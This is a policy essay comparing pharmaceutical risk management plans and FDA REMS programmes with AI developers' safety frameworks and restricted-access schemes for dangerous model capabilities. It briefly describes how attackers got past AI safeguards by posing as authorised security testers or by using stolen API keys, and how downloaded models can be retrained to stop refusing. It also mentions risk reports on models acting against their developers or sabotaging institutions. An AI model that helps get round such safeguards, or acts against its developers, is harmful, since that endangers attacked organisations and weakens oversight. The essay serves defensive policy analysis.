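The safety specification has a short module on misuse. The company must consider whether people might use the drug for illegal purposes and, if so, discuss in part V how to limit this. The remedies include smaller packs and controlled access. A company can also change the drug itself, as Roche did when it added a blue dye to its sedative Rohypnol so that the tablets would colour a drink.

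These remedies suit misuse because they don't depend on the misuser's good intentions. AI developers have rough equivalents. They can limit requests per account, as a small pack limits tablets, or verify customers before giving them access to a dangerous ability. A hidden mark in generated images works somewhat like the dye, since both help other people notice what they have been given.

The remedies also burden legitimate users. Small packs make people with chronic pain go to the pharmacy more often, and a limit on requests slows down programmers as well as fraudsters. Drug regulators accept such burdens when the danger is large enough, but they expect the company to justify the restriction.

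For most medicines the answer to the misuse question is short, because few drugs attract criminals. A general-purpose AI model attracts many kinds of criminal, so a single module would be too small. Each important type of misuse would need its own entry in the list of safety concerns, with its own studies and measures.

### When a concern can leave the list

A company can ask to remove a concern as it learns more. An important potential risk can come off the list if new evidence doesn't support the original suspicion, if the harm turns out to be less serious than the company expected, or if no further study could reasonably be expected to clarify the risk. If the evidence gets stronger, the company reclassifies the risk as an important identified risk.

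Important identified risks are harder to remove from the list. The company has to understand the risk well, and usually the drug has been on sale for a long time with no extra studies outstanding. The precautions should also already be part of normal care, for example through treatment guidelines. A removed risk still exists, and its warning stays in the product information.

Missing information can come off the list when data become available, or when no feasible study would provide them. The second rule makes sense for drugs, since there is little point in promising a study that can't be done. In an AI plan, it would reward developers for not knowing how people use their models. A developer that lets people download its model could argue that this question should come off the list because its own logs could never answer it. It would be better to keep the question open and look for evidence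 elsewhere, such as police records and reports from victims.

The idea that precautions become part of normal practice doesn't transfer to AI misuse either. Doctors want to protect their patients, so once they learn to order a liver test, they will probably keep ordering it. People who misuse AI have no such reason to follow precautions.

### Whether the measures work

A company that uses additional measures must also check their effect. EMA distinguishes between process indicators, such as whether doctors received and understood a letter, and outcome indicators, such as whether fewer patients were harmed. Process indicators are easier to collect. The survey in the Stevens-Johnson example would probably show whether cancer specialists knew about the warning, but not whether fewer patients developed the syndrome.

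The epilepsy drug valproate shows why the difference matters. About one in ten children whose mothers take it during pregnancy are born with a malformation, and more have problems with development. In 2014 EMA strengthened the warnings and asked companies to give doctors and patients educational materials. In 2018, more than three years later, it concluded after a second review that women were still not always getting the information they needed. It then banned the drug in pregnancy for migraine and bipolar disorder, and required a pregnancy prevention programme for women and girls who could have children.

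A limit on pack size has worked better against deliberate harm. In September 1998 Britain restricted packs of paracetamol, a common painkiller that destroys the liver in overdose, to 32 tablets in pharmacies and 16 in other shops. Keith Hawton and colleagues estimated in the *BMJ* in 2013 that the change had cut deaths from paracetamol overdose in England and Wales by 43%, or about 765 fewer deaths in just over 11 years. Deaths from other kinds of poisoning also fell somewhat over the period, but allowing for this made little difference to the estimate.

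Two cases can't establish a general rule, but they fit a plausible explanation. The valproate warnings depended on doctors passing them on and patients being able to act on them, whereas the smaller packs worked even if nobody read the leaflet. A developer's usage policy is like the valproate warnings, and a filter or an access limit is more like the smaller packs.

The paracetamol result might be too optimistic a guide to AI misuse. Many overdoses are impulsive, and having to visit a second shop can be enough to stop someone in a crisis. A gang that makes money from fraud will make the extra effort. Measures against AI misuse therefore need their own outcome indicators, and the number of accounts a developer closes is only a process indicator.

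The reform of EU medicines law, which negotiators agreed in December 2025, may reduce the number of plans. The European Commission's original 2023 proposal would have excused makers of generics and biosimilars (close copies of biological drugs) from filing a plan, unless the original drug needed additional measures. A generic usually has the same risks as the original, so a second plan adds little. Similarly, an AI rule could let companies that build products on another developer's model rely on that developer's plan, unless they removed a safeguard or gave the model a new dangerous ability.

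### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, that version defined levels of model capability and the protections each level required. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the protections in place before reaching the next level. The promise was somewhat like a condition of a drug licence, except that Anthropic could withdraw it.

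Anthropic did withdraw it in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026; version 3.4 is dated 8 July), Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic now separates the protections it plans to provide regardless of what its competitors do from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

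Anthropic still makes two narrower promises to delay. The first applies if it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are weaker. A model counts as highly capable if it crosses a threshold for automating AI research, so a surge in hacking or fraud by customers would not trigger either promise.

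People disagree about how much the change matters. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at the company, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. The blogger thezvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Both can be right, because the old pledge was never binding but was specific enough that outsiders could see when Anthropic gave it up.

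The core of the policy is a table much like the one in part V of a drug plan. Each row lists a threshold, Anthropic's planned protections and its recommendations for the industry. For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, the protections include classifiers, access controls for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the safeguards, and threat intelligence.

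Two of the table's four rows cover chemical and biological weapons, one covers models that might sabotage the institutions relying on them, and one covers automated research. Hacking has no row, although Anthropic counted 832 accounts it had banned for hacking in a single year. The company still has safeguards against hacking under its usage policy, but the framework doesn't commit it to any particular study or measure.

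Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, which combine some features of the periodic report and the risk management plan. They come out every three to six months, within 30 days of their coverage date, while drug companies get 70 days. In each report Anthropic must describe its protections and how well they work, explain changes since the last report, discuss any goals it failed to meet, and say whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks.

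Anthropic promises to keep to the protections it describes in a Risk Report, or to track and report any noteworthy changes, generally in a later report. It can therefore drop a protection before reporting the change, whereas a drug company would need the regulator's agreement before dropping an additional measure. The public may not learn of Anthropic's change for up to six months.

The thresholds depend mainly on what a model could do, while a drug plan also covers what the drug has already done. The rows in Anthropic's table are therefore closer to important potential risks than to identified ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) devotes more than 60 pages to the danger that a model might act against its developer's wishes, with separate claims, evidence and limitations. A plan on misuse could be just as detailed. But the policy doesn't require a count of misuse cases, so a reader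 couldn't use the reports to tell whether a protection had reduced them.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals with dates, is the closest counterpart to a drug company's planned studies. One goal, archived in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, was to build an internal method by 1 January 2027 that found weaknesses in the company's chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its reward programme together. Anthropic compared its automated system with the results of programmes it ran between 20 April and 11 September 2026, and recorded the goal as completed on 6 October. Unlike many safety promises, the goal had a clear question, a comparison group and a deadline, but Anthropic chose the test, judged the result and took the goal off the list.

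### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's nearest equivalent. The April 2025 version tracks three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Models that reach the High level require safeguards before release, and those that reach the Critical level also require them during development. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks in a separate document on its compliance with California and EU law.

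The Decoder reports that OpenAI decides which possible harms to track by asking whether they are plausible, measurable, severe, novel and irreversible. These criteria limit the list as the word "important" does in a drug plan, but they exclude more. Romance scams would fail the novelty test however many people lost money, because AI can make them much cheaper but didn't invent them. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion in 2025, so its framework has no entry for influence operations, the main subject of several of its threat reports.

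The framework is stronger than Anthropic's on hacking because it gives cybersecurity its own levels and safeguards. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how the company used them in August 2026. After a few days of tests on its upcoming model Astra, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capabilities, and announced this before the model's release. Drug companies similarly have to plan for an important potential risk before they know whether it is real.

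OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). Anthropic gave up its pause pledge for a related reason. Drug companies compete too, but when one maker of a substance has to warn about liver failure, regulators expect the same warning from the others, so no company loses sales by being the only one to warn. No authority can set the same requirements for all AI developers, and their fear of losing ground to a careless rival is reasonable.

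OpenAI plans to publish safeguards reports, which would show how well its protections work and help it decide whether to release a model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the 2025 version for saying almost nothing about how sure OpenAI has to be that a safeguard works. Without a standard set in advance, the company could call a filter that stops 70% of attacks in a test either a success or a failure, and it would have a commercial reason to call it a success.

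### A plan entry for cyber misuse

A plan entry for hacking could follow the structure of the drug plan and set such a standard in advance. A good example is the method GTG-1002 used against Claude Code, in which the attackers posed as security testers. The entry below is for an imaginary developer, and its numbers are illustrative.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Safety concern | Customers break into computer systems by presenting an attack as authorised security testing |
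| Classification | Important identified risk, because investigators have confirmed intrusions |
| Missing information | Use under contracts that prevent the developer from storing conversations; what groups do after a ban |
| Study 1 | Every three months, outside testers run 200 disguised attacks on each model and record how many the safeguards stop |
| Study 2 | By 30 June, the developer compares the attacks it found with those reported by victims and other developers |
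| Measures for all customers | Classifiers, closing of accounts, detection of groups that return |
| Additional measure | Only verified security professionals can use the strongest hacking abilities |
| Process indicator | Share of test attacks stopped; target 80% |
| Outcome indicators | Confirmed break-ins; time from first harmful request to ban; number of banned groups that return |
| Cost to legitimate users | Share of verified professionals' ordinary requests that the safeguards refuse |
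| If the target is missed twice running | The developer limits the affected abilities to verified professionals until a test meets the target |
| Next update | With the next periodic report, or before the release of a model with stronger hacking abilities |

As in the signal table, the method has its own entry, which stays on the list for as long as the method works.

With 200 test attacks, chance alone could move the result by five or six percentage points in either direction. A single score of 76% would therefore be weak evidence that the safeguards had fallen below 80%, so the entry requires two misses in a row. A larger test would allow a faster response, and for the most dangerous abilities the extra testing would probably be worthwhile.

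Even a filter that stops 80% of attempts can fail against an attacker who opens new accounts and keeps trying. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success and the attempts are independent, five attempts give a 67% chance that at least one succeeds. The time it takes to ban an attacker and the ability to recognise a returning group can therefore matter more than the share of single attempts that the filter stops.

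A drug plan doesn't normally include a rule for missed targets, and doesn't need one, because the regulator can decide what should happen next if the company's measures fail. An AI developer without such a regulator would be deciding about its own product after seeing the bad result. A rule written in advance would at least make it obvious if the developer changed its mind.

The row on legitimate users is there because a developer could meet the target by refusing all questions about security, which would stop every test attack but also harm the people who defend hospitals and banks. The developer would have to report both figures for the same models and the same weeks.

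### Misusers respond to the measures

People who misuse a product can change their methods in response to a warning, unlike a drug's chemistry. In 2010 the maker of the American painkiller OxyContin introduced a tablet that was harder to crush and inject. Misuse of the drug fell, but the economists Abby Alpert, David Powell and Rosalie Liccardo Pacula found that heroin deaths rose more in states where OxyContin misuse had been more common. AI misusers can switch faster, because opening an account with another developer takes minutes. Anthropic declines to guarantee its protections against biological and chemical weapons because of what it calls "continually adaptive attackers". A plan for AI misuse therefore needs tests that the developer repeats with new methods, and outcome indicators that cover other companies' models as well as its own.

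### Who can rewrite the plan

A drug company drafts its plan, but the regulator assesses it, can ask for changes and has to agree to later versions. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out its Responsible Scaling Policy, propose changes to that policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to oversee its public mission. The chief executive and the officer also make the final decision on whether a Risk Report is adequate, unless Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that competitors already create, in which case the board and the trust must approve the report.

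Anthropic amended the policy four times between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some of the changes made outside scrutiny easier. Version 3.2 let the trust request an external review of a Risk Report, and version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose when it had removed material from the public version. But version 3.4 also redefined the threshold for automated AI research. Under the new wording, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools made research dramatically faster but other factors kept the overall rate of progress constant.

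Anthropic says it made the change because the threshold is meant to capture self-reinforcing progress, which it admits has been difficult to define. That is a fair reason, but later events show how much depends on the company's own judgement. On 5 November, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It had access to a good deal of private data, though Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review.

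Five days later Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which the company based its decision on the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A document dated the day before the filing concluded, with some uncertainty, that Anthropic's newest released model had not itself met the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true. But Anthropic's remaining promises to delay depend on whether it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model. In the EU, a company and its regulator would have to settle such a question together.

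Anthropic can also do more than it has promised. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next model from November to January. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, described the six-week training delay as a precaution, not a response to a particular danger. This is some evidence that a company can act cautiously without a binding pledge. Such caution would be easier to rely on if outsiders knew in advance what would lead to a pause and what would have to change before it ended.

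California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk and follow it, or face civil penalties. But each developer still chooses most of what it promises, so one that promises little would find it easier to comply than one with an ambitious plan.

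## US programmes that restrict who may supply and receive a drug

The strictest risk minimisation measures in the United States are in REMS programmes, which let the FDA restrict who may prescribe, supply and receive a drug. The closest practice in AI is to give only selected customers access to a model's strongest hacking or biology abilities.

### When the FDA can require a REMS

The U.S. Code's *Risk evaluation and mitigation strategies* contains the current text of section 505-1, the law behind these programmes. The FDA can require a REMS for a new drug, or impose one later if it learns something new about a serious risk, even from a reanalysis of old data. If the FDA imposes one later, the maker normally has 120 days to propose a programme.

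The law lists six factors that the FDA must consider for a new drug:

- how many people are likely to use it
- how serious their disease is
- how much the drug is likely to help
- how long patients will take it
- how serious its known or possible harms are, and how often the same harms occur in these patients anyway
- whether the active ingredient is new

No single factor determines whether the FDA requires a REMS. According to the agency's 2019 guidance, a rare harm can justify one if it is severe enough. If the harm is permanent, the FDA may require doctors to have special training and to make sure that patients understand the danger before starting the drug. The FDA also considers whether doctors already know how to manage the risk, and this factor later helped to end two of the best-known programmes.

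### The components of a REMS

Most REMS combine several components, and the FDA chooses them according to the risk.

| Component | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Timetable | Dates on which the company must assess the programme |
| Medication guide or package insert | Safety information that patients receive with the drug |
| Communication plan | Letters to doctors and information through professional societies |
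| Packaging and disposal | Single-dose packs, packs for a set number of days, or a safe way to discard leftovers, if the drug carries a serious risk of overdose or abuse |
| Elements to assure safe use | Restrictions on who may prescribe, supply or receive the drug |
| Implementation system | The company's way of checking that pharmacies and clinics follow some of these restrictions |

Congress added packaging and disposal, which resembles Britain's limit on paracetamol packs, in 2018.

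The elements to assure safe use are the strictest part. The FDA can require one or more of the following:

- training, experience or certification for prescribers
- certification for the pharmacies or clinics that dispense the drug
- dispensing only in certain places, such as hospitals
- proof that the patient can take the drug safely, such as a laboratory result
- monitoring of each patient
- enrolment of each patient in a registry

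The FDA can impose these restrictions only if it would otherwise refuse or withdraw approval of the drug. Each restriction must be proportionate to a specific risk listed on the drug's label and must not unduly burden patients, especially those who are gravely ill or live far from a doctor. Within 30 days of imposing one, the FDA must publish an explanation of how the restriction will reduce the risk.

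### How clozapine reached a patient

Clozapine is a drug for people with severe schizophrenia whom other medicines have not helped. It can cause severe neutropenia, a shortage of white blood cells that can lead to fatal infections. Until 2025, American patients could get it only through a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS).

1. The doctor enrolled in the programme. The standard steps in FDA's *REMS Document Technical Conformance Guide* (2023), a template for all REMS, include reading the safety material, passing a test and sending in an enrolment form.
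2. The doctor enrolled the patient, ordered a blood test and reported the white cell count to the programme.
3. The pharmacy enrolled as well. Without enrolment it could not order clozapine from a wholesaler.
4. Before handing over the tablets, the pharmacist checked that the patient was enrolled and that the blood count was on record.
5. The patient had further blood tests for as long as treatment continued, because the risk falls after the first months but never disappears.

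Each step checked an earlier one. If a doctor forgot the blood test, the pharmacist would notice. But the pharmacist also had to withhold the drug if the doctor had done the test and failed to report it, so a paperwork error could interrupt a severely ill patient's treatment.

The legal duty under these programmes falls mostly on the drug's maker. The FDA's template requires the company to ensure that doctors, pharmacies and patients comply, although none of them work for the company. An AI developer would be in a similar position if a law made it responsible for checking its customers.

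Companies often cannot measure a programme's overall goal directly, so the template also requires separate objectives that are specific and measurable. A company could easily count the blood tests done under a clozapine programme, for instance, but not the infections they prevented.

### Assessments, changes and penalties

The company must assess its programme within 18 months of approval, within three years, and again in the seventh year. The FDA can ask for more frequent assessments, and for the most serious risks it often wants them every six months or every year. After three years, it can drop the timetable if it finds that the company has identified the risks and is managing them well. In each assessment, the company has to report how far the programme is meeting each of its goals or whether something should change.

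The FDA's internal procedure, *Review of Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) Assessment Reports* (2024), gives the agency 180 days to review an assessment. The agency sends the company a letter if a report is late or lacks required data. A review can take longer if the company sends more data or the analysis is difficult.

A company can propose a change to its programme at any time, including the removal of a restriction, but it must give adequate reasons. The FDA can order the company to propose a change if the programme is too weak or burdens the health system too much. If the FDA misses its deadline for a decision, the existing programme stays in force. A company that disagrees about the programme's elements can often take the dispute to the Drug Safety Oversight Board, a panel of government scientists and health practitioners, but it cannot ask the board to overturn the decision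 to require a REMS.

A company that breaks the rules of its programme loses the right to ship the drug between states, and can also be fined. The shipping ban is the more serious threat for a drug with large sales. In 2013 the fines were up to $250,000 per violation and $1 million in a single proceeding, rising to $10 million if the violations continued.

### Programmes that competitors share

Several companies may sell the same restricted drug. If each ran its own programme, a pharmacist might have to enrol with every company and check a different database for each brand. In a shared programme, the companies use one system.

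The law used to require generic makers to share a system with the original drug's maker unless the FDA granted an exception. Since December 2019, a generic may have a separate system if it is equally safe, but the FDA can require a shared one if no separate system would meet the requirements.

The change makes sense because the maker of the original drug has little reason to help a cheaper competitor enter the market. Under two other clauses that address the same problem, a company may not use a safety restriction to block or delay a competitor's approval, and it does not violate its REMS by supplying samples to another firm developing a version of the drug.

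Sharing a programme can also simplify reporting. Companies can submit an assessment to a common file, and the FDA can reply to one contact for the group. Generic drug makers generally don't have to file separate assessments if the original drug's maker is part of the programme, but they should contribute data.

### What the inspector general found

The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, reviewed the system's first years in *FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data to Determine Whether REMS Improve Drug Safety* (2013). The FDA approved 199 REMS between 2008 and 2011. Of these, 119 required only a medication guide, 48 had a communication plan as their strictest component, and 32 had elements to assure safe use. By the end of 2011 the FDA had dropped 100 of the 199, nearly all of them medication-guide programmes, because it can require a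 medication guide without a REMS.

Investigators then compared companies' assessments of 49 programmes with the plans that the FDA had sent the companies, and read the FDA reviewers' conclusions. Twenty-three assessments lacked information that the FDA had asked for, including more than half of those for the strictest programmes. Ten were late, by a median of 17 days.

FDA reviewers concluded that 7 of the 49 programmes were meeting all of their goals and 21 were not. They could not tell for 17 and gave no conclusion for the other four. The inspector general relied on these judgements and did not test the programmes, so the numbers don't show how many programmes protected patients, and a programme that missed one goal could still prevent deaths.

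In one case, a company had not said how many pharmacies it had barred from dispensing its drug for breaking the rules. Without that number, the FDA could not know whether the company enforced its own restrictions.

The FDA could have fined companies for late assessments but had never done so. It had no power to punish a company for leaving out data requested in an assessment plan, because the plans were not enforceable. The inspector general advised it to ask Congress for that power. The FDA aimed to review assessments within 60 days but did so for only one of the 29 that the investigators timed, which left companies less time to fix problems before the next assessment.

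### The opioid programmes

The opioid programmes were a harder test because the harm came partly from deliberate misuse. *FDA's Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies*, by the HHS Office of Inspector General, examined two of them using companies' assessments, FDA reviews and inspection reports from 2011 to 2017, along with staff interviews.

One programme covered transmucosal immediate-release fentanyl (TIRF), a fast-acting form absorbed through the lining of the mouth or nose. It is for sudden cancer pain in people who already take opioids regularly. A dose can stop the breathing of people who are not used to opioids, so the programme was supposed to keep the drug away from them.

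The companies' data suggested that they were missing some goals, and for other goals the data were too poor to judge. From 2014 to 2017, the FDA kept asking for better data. Jeffrey Rollman and colleagues reviewed thousands of pages of FDA documents and reported in *JAMA* in 2019 that, according to insurance claims, between about 35% and 55% of patients who received these drugs appeared not to be opioid-tolerant. Claims can miss prescriptions that patients paid for themselves, so the true share may be lower. Even so, the figures suggest that the programme was not working as intended.

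The other programme covered long-acting opioids and relied mainly on voluntary training for doctors. The drugs' makers repeatedly missed their targets for the number of doctors trained, and some undermined the training with deceptive marketing. The FDA could not tell whether the programme was reducing overdoses and abuse, partly because nobody had measured them properly before it began. The HHS Office of Inspector General notes that the FDA also could not separate the programme's effect from that of other state and federal campaigns against opioid abuse running at the same time.

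Both were shared programmes that pooled data across drugs, which could hide a problem with one product. A shared system is easier for pharmacists, but the regulator still needs separate figures for each company.

In 2019 the FDA proposed a patient registry for TIRF drugs and documents showing that each patient was opioid-tolerant, which would give it better evidence. But the new goals no longer said that doctors should prescribe the drugs only to appropriate patients, and the inspector general worried that doctors might take this as permission to prescribe them for ordinary pain. For long-acting opioids, by contrast, the FDA replaced goals based on harm with goals based on training in 2018. These were easier to assess, but meeting them would be weaker evidence that people were safer.

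### Why the FDA ended the clozapine and CAR-T programmes

In 2025 the FDA removed two strict programmes and said in both cases that the risk remained. It stopped expecting participation in the clozapine REMS on 24 February, according to *Important Information Regarding FDA Release of Clozapine REMS* (2025), a notice from ACCP, a professional body for clinical pharmacists. The FDA formally ended the programme on 13 June.

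The FDA asked whether clozapine's risk of causing neutropenia had changed since the drug's approval in 1989, whether doctors knew more about it, and how often they tested patients' blood (FDA, 2025). The evidence included published studies, reports of side effects, and research with a Boston hospital, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the FDA's own network of health records. The data covered 20 years and confirmed that the risk is greatest in the first months of treatment and that frequent blood tests are still necessary. Doctors appeared to understand the risk better than in 1989, and medical training covered it more widely.

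In November 2024, a committee of outside advisers generally agreed that testing should continue, but that reporting the results to a central programme was no longer necessary. Patients and carers said at the meeting that the programme could get in the way of treatment. The FDA therefore kept the boxed warning, the strongest kind on a US label, and its recommendation of regular blood tests. It removed only the enrolment and the pharmacist's check.

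The second programme covered CAR-T therapies, in which doctors alter a patient's own immune cells to attack a cancer. The altered cells can provoke a dangerous immune reaction or damage the nervous system. Hospitals had to be certified and keep tocilizumab, which treats the immune reaction, on site for immediate use.

FDA (2025) announced the end of these requirements on 26 June for approved products that target two particular proteins on cancer cells. It found that specialists had enough experience and established guidelines, and that reports of the two side effects had remained stable. Companies must still report adverse events and follow patients for 15 years to look for new cancers and other late effects. Under the new label, doctors should monitor patients for at least two weeks, with daily checks for at least the first week.

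The FDA expected patients in rural areas to benefit most from ending the programme, since they may live far from a certified hospital. The professional society ASTCT, whose members give these treatments, had campaigned for the change. ASTCT's *FDA Eliminate REMS for BCMA- and CD19-Directed Autologous CAR T Cell Immunotherapies* (2025) describes a 2023 workshop where more than 70 clinicians, regulators, manufacturers and others discussed whether the programme was still needed. The society's members had an interest in less paperwork, but they would also see the harm if the change was a mistake.

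### The argument for programmes with weak evidence

Under the legal test for the strictest REMS elements, the FDA should impose them only on drugs that it would otherwise keep off the market. The fair comparison is therefore with patients who could not get the drug at all. A critic could reasonably say that the restrictions delay treatment, take up pharmacists' and doctors' time, and are rarely shown to save lives. But for someone with schizophrenia whom nothing else has helped, a drug that requires blood tests is much better than no drug.

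Missing data are also not evidence that a programme has failed. If the programme stops a pharmacist from giving clozapine to a patient with a dangerously low white cell count, any death this prevents goes unrecorded. A trial that gave some patients the drug without monitoring would be unethical.

The defence gets weaker over time, because a restriction that is justified in a drug's first year may be unnecessary once every specialist takes the precaution anyway. The FDA ended the clozapine programme more than 35 years after approving the drug, and the programme probably became unnecessary before then. But doctors may have learned to test patients partly because the programme required it. If health records from after 2025 show that doctors test much less often, the FDA probably ended the programme too soon.

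### Restricted access to the strongest AI models

OpenAI and Anthropic already restrict access to some abilities. In September 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, a possibility it had been unable to rule out in August. It planned to give the model's full hacking abilities only to a small group of testers, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Other customers can use Astra, but their version refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI plans to widen access and loosen the restrictions for some users through its Daybreak programme.

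Anthropic instead sells Claude Fable 5 to the general public with biology filters and limits Claude Mythos 5 to selected customers. It wrote in the models' system card (June 2026) that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It still judged the model to be below its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

These arrangements resemble the strictest REMS. The company thinks the full product is useful but too dangerous to release to everyone, so it restricts supply instead of withholding it. Hospitals and banks can then use a strong model to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers do. But the FDA decides which drugs need a restriction and must publish its reasons, while AI developers decide for themselves which models to restrict.

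### Who would be the prescriber and the pharmacist

A doctor examines the patient and takes professional responsibility for the prescription, and a pharmacist makes a separate check before dispensing the drug. For restricted AI models, the developer usually does both jobs, deciding whether a customer qualifies and running the software that allows or refuses each request. The developer also earns money from the customer. Pharmacists earn money from sales too, but they can lose their professional licence and do not make the drug.

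The drug roles could be filled as follows.

| Drug programme | Possible AI counterpart | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Certified prescriber | An employer or institution that vouches for the user and the task | A criminal can set up a false company |
| Certified pharmacy | The developer or cloud company that checks each request | It profits from the customer |
| Blood test | Signed permission to test a named network, or a biosafety committee's approval of an experiment | Documents can be forged, and the work can change after approval |
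| Patient registry | A list of verified users, with the tasks they may perform | Stolen accounts |

An equivalent of the clozapine blood test would probably add the most. Checking that someone works for a security company confirms who they are, but not whose network they are attacking. If a customer had to submit written permission from the network's owner, the developer could limit the model to that network and let the permission expire. Clozapine patients also had to keep providing new results, because a good result goes out of date.

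This would have hindered the GTG-1002 group, which posed as security testers. The group would have had to forge a permission for each of about 30 targets, and a phone call to any of them could have exposed it. Honest testers would also start more slowly. Someone who discovers a break-in cannot wait three days for approval, so a programme would need an emergency route, which attackers would also try to use.

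Accounts can still be stolen when access is restricted to verified people. The hacktivist in Anthropic's September report used other customers' API keys for a month. An account with fewer safeguards would be a more valuable target, so developers should require stronger login checks on it than on ordinary accounts.

Clozapine patients want their treatment to go well, whereas a customer with access to a restricted AI model may be the source of the danger. The opioid programmes are therefore a closer comparison than the clozapine programme, and their results were much worse. Their record is a reason not to rely on training, and a person who wants to hack a hospital could finish an online course on responsible use in an afternoon.

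### What a periodic assessment would measure

OpenAI started releasing Astra on 3 September 2026, so under the REMS timetable the first assessment would be due by March 2028. A six-month interval, which the FDA already uses for some of the most serious drug risks, would be more sensible. The assessment should continue from one model to the next, like a company-wide misuse report.

The goal could be to prevent serious attacks by people with restricted access while letting defenders do their work. As with drugs, that goal is hard to measure directly, so the developer would need objectives for each part.

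| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Does the developer check applicants properly? | Applications received, refused and later found to be false |
| Does it enforce the rules? | Customers removed, with reasons; time between a violation and removal |
| Do approved customers stay within their permission? | Random audits of approved tasks |
| Can others reach the restricted abilities? | Tests from ordinary accounts; known cases of stolen access |
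| Does the programme block useful work? | Waiting times and refusal rates, with separate figures for small organisations |

Misuse reports should also include the number of certified customers, but only as background, because a developer could certify thousands of security professionals and still give access to one criminal group that did most of the damage.

Audits would have limits too. Suppose a programme has 5,000 approved accounts and auditors examine 300 at random without finding any misuse. By the rule of three, which also applies to drug trials, the share of misused accounts is probably below 1%, but 1% would be 50 accounts. That would be far too many if the user of each could break into several organisations. The developer could narrow the range by auditing more accounts, and in a programme this small it could eventually check them all.

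The opioid reviews suggest two precautions. The developer should record attacks and refusals for a few months before the restriction starts, or at least before it changes, because the FDA had no baseline for its opioid programmes and never made up for the lack of one. Whoever receives the assessments should also be able to demand missing data, because a plan that lists the right measures achieves little if the company can leave half of them blank.

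Clozapine also raises the question of when an AI restriction should end. An AI developer could fairly lift one if audits found little misuse and its ordinary filters could now do the same job. It might also lift one because a competitor had started selling the same ability without checks, which would make the restriction nearly useless but the danger greater than before. The assessment should therefore include the reason for lifting the restriction.

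### One programme for several developers

AI developers could share an access programme more easily than drug makers in some respects. Drug makers share a system because they sell the same substance. AI models differ, but a customer's identity and permission to test a network are the same whichever model the customer uses. A hospital's security team could apply once and then use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. A customer removed for an attack would lose access to all of them, instead of opening an account with the next company.

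With a shared list, a researcher wrongly rejected by one developer would lose access to every strong model at once, so the programme would need an appeal to someone outside the company that rejected her. The list would also identify people with access to dangerous abilities, and intelligence services would want to steal it. Developers could reduce that risk by letting each company check whether an applicant is approved, without giving any of them the whole list.

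If the largest AI companies wrote the entry rules, they could set fees or technical requirements that a smaller developer could not meet. A rule like the one for generic drugs would let a smaller company run its own programme if it gave the same protection. Somebody would have to judge whether the two programmes were equally safe, as the FDA does for drugs. Without a regulator, companies could voluntarily recognise each other's checks, but each would have a commercial reason to accept customers that the others had turned down.

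Assessments would have to give separate figures for each developer. Pooled figures could mask a company that approved nearly everyone if its competitors were stricter, much as pooled data could mask a problem with one opioid.

### Models that anyone can download

All of these restrictions depend on the supplier being able to stop supplying the drug. A clozapine patient had to return to the pharmacy, and a pharmacy that broke the rules could not order more. An AI developer that runs a model on its own servers can also stop supplying it, since each request is a new supply.

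A developer loses that power when it releases a model's weights, the numbers that store what the model learned in training. Anyone with the files can copy them, run the model privately and pass it on, as if a drug company had given away a machine that makes unlimited tablets. Filters on the developer's servers no longer apply, and a skilled user can often train the model to stop refusing requests. If the developer later discovers a dangerous use, it cannot recall the copies.

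Some restrictions could still work for downloadable models, because large models need expensive hardware and many people use them through companies that host them. Those companies could check customers as pharmacies do. This would stop casual misuse, but not misuse by government-backed hacking groups, which can afford their own hardware.

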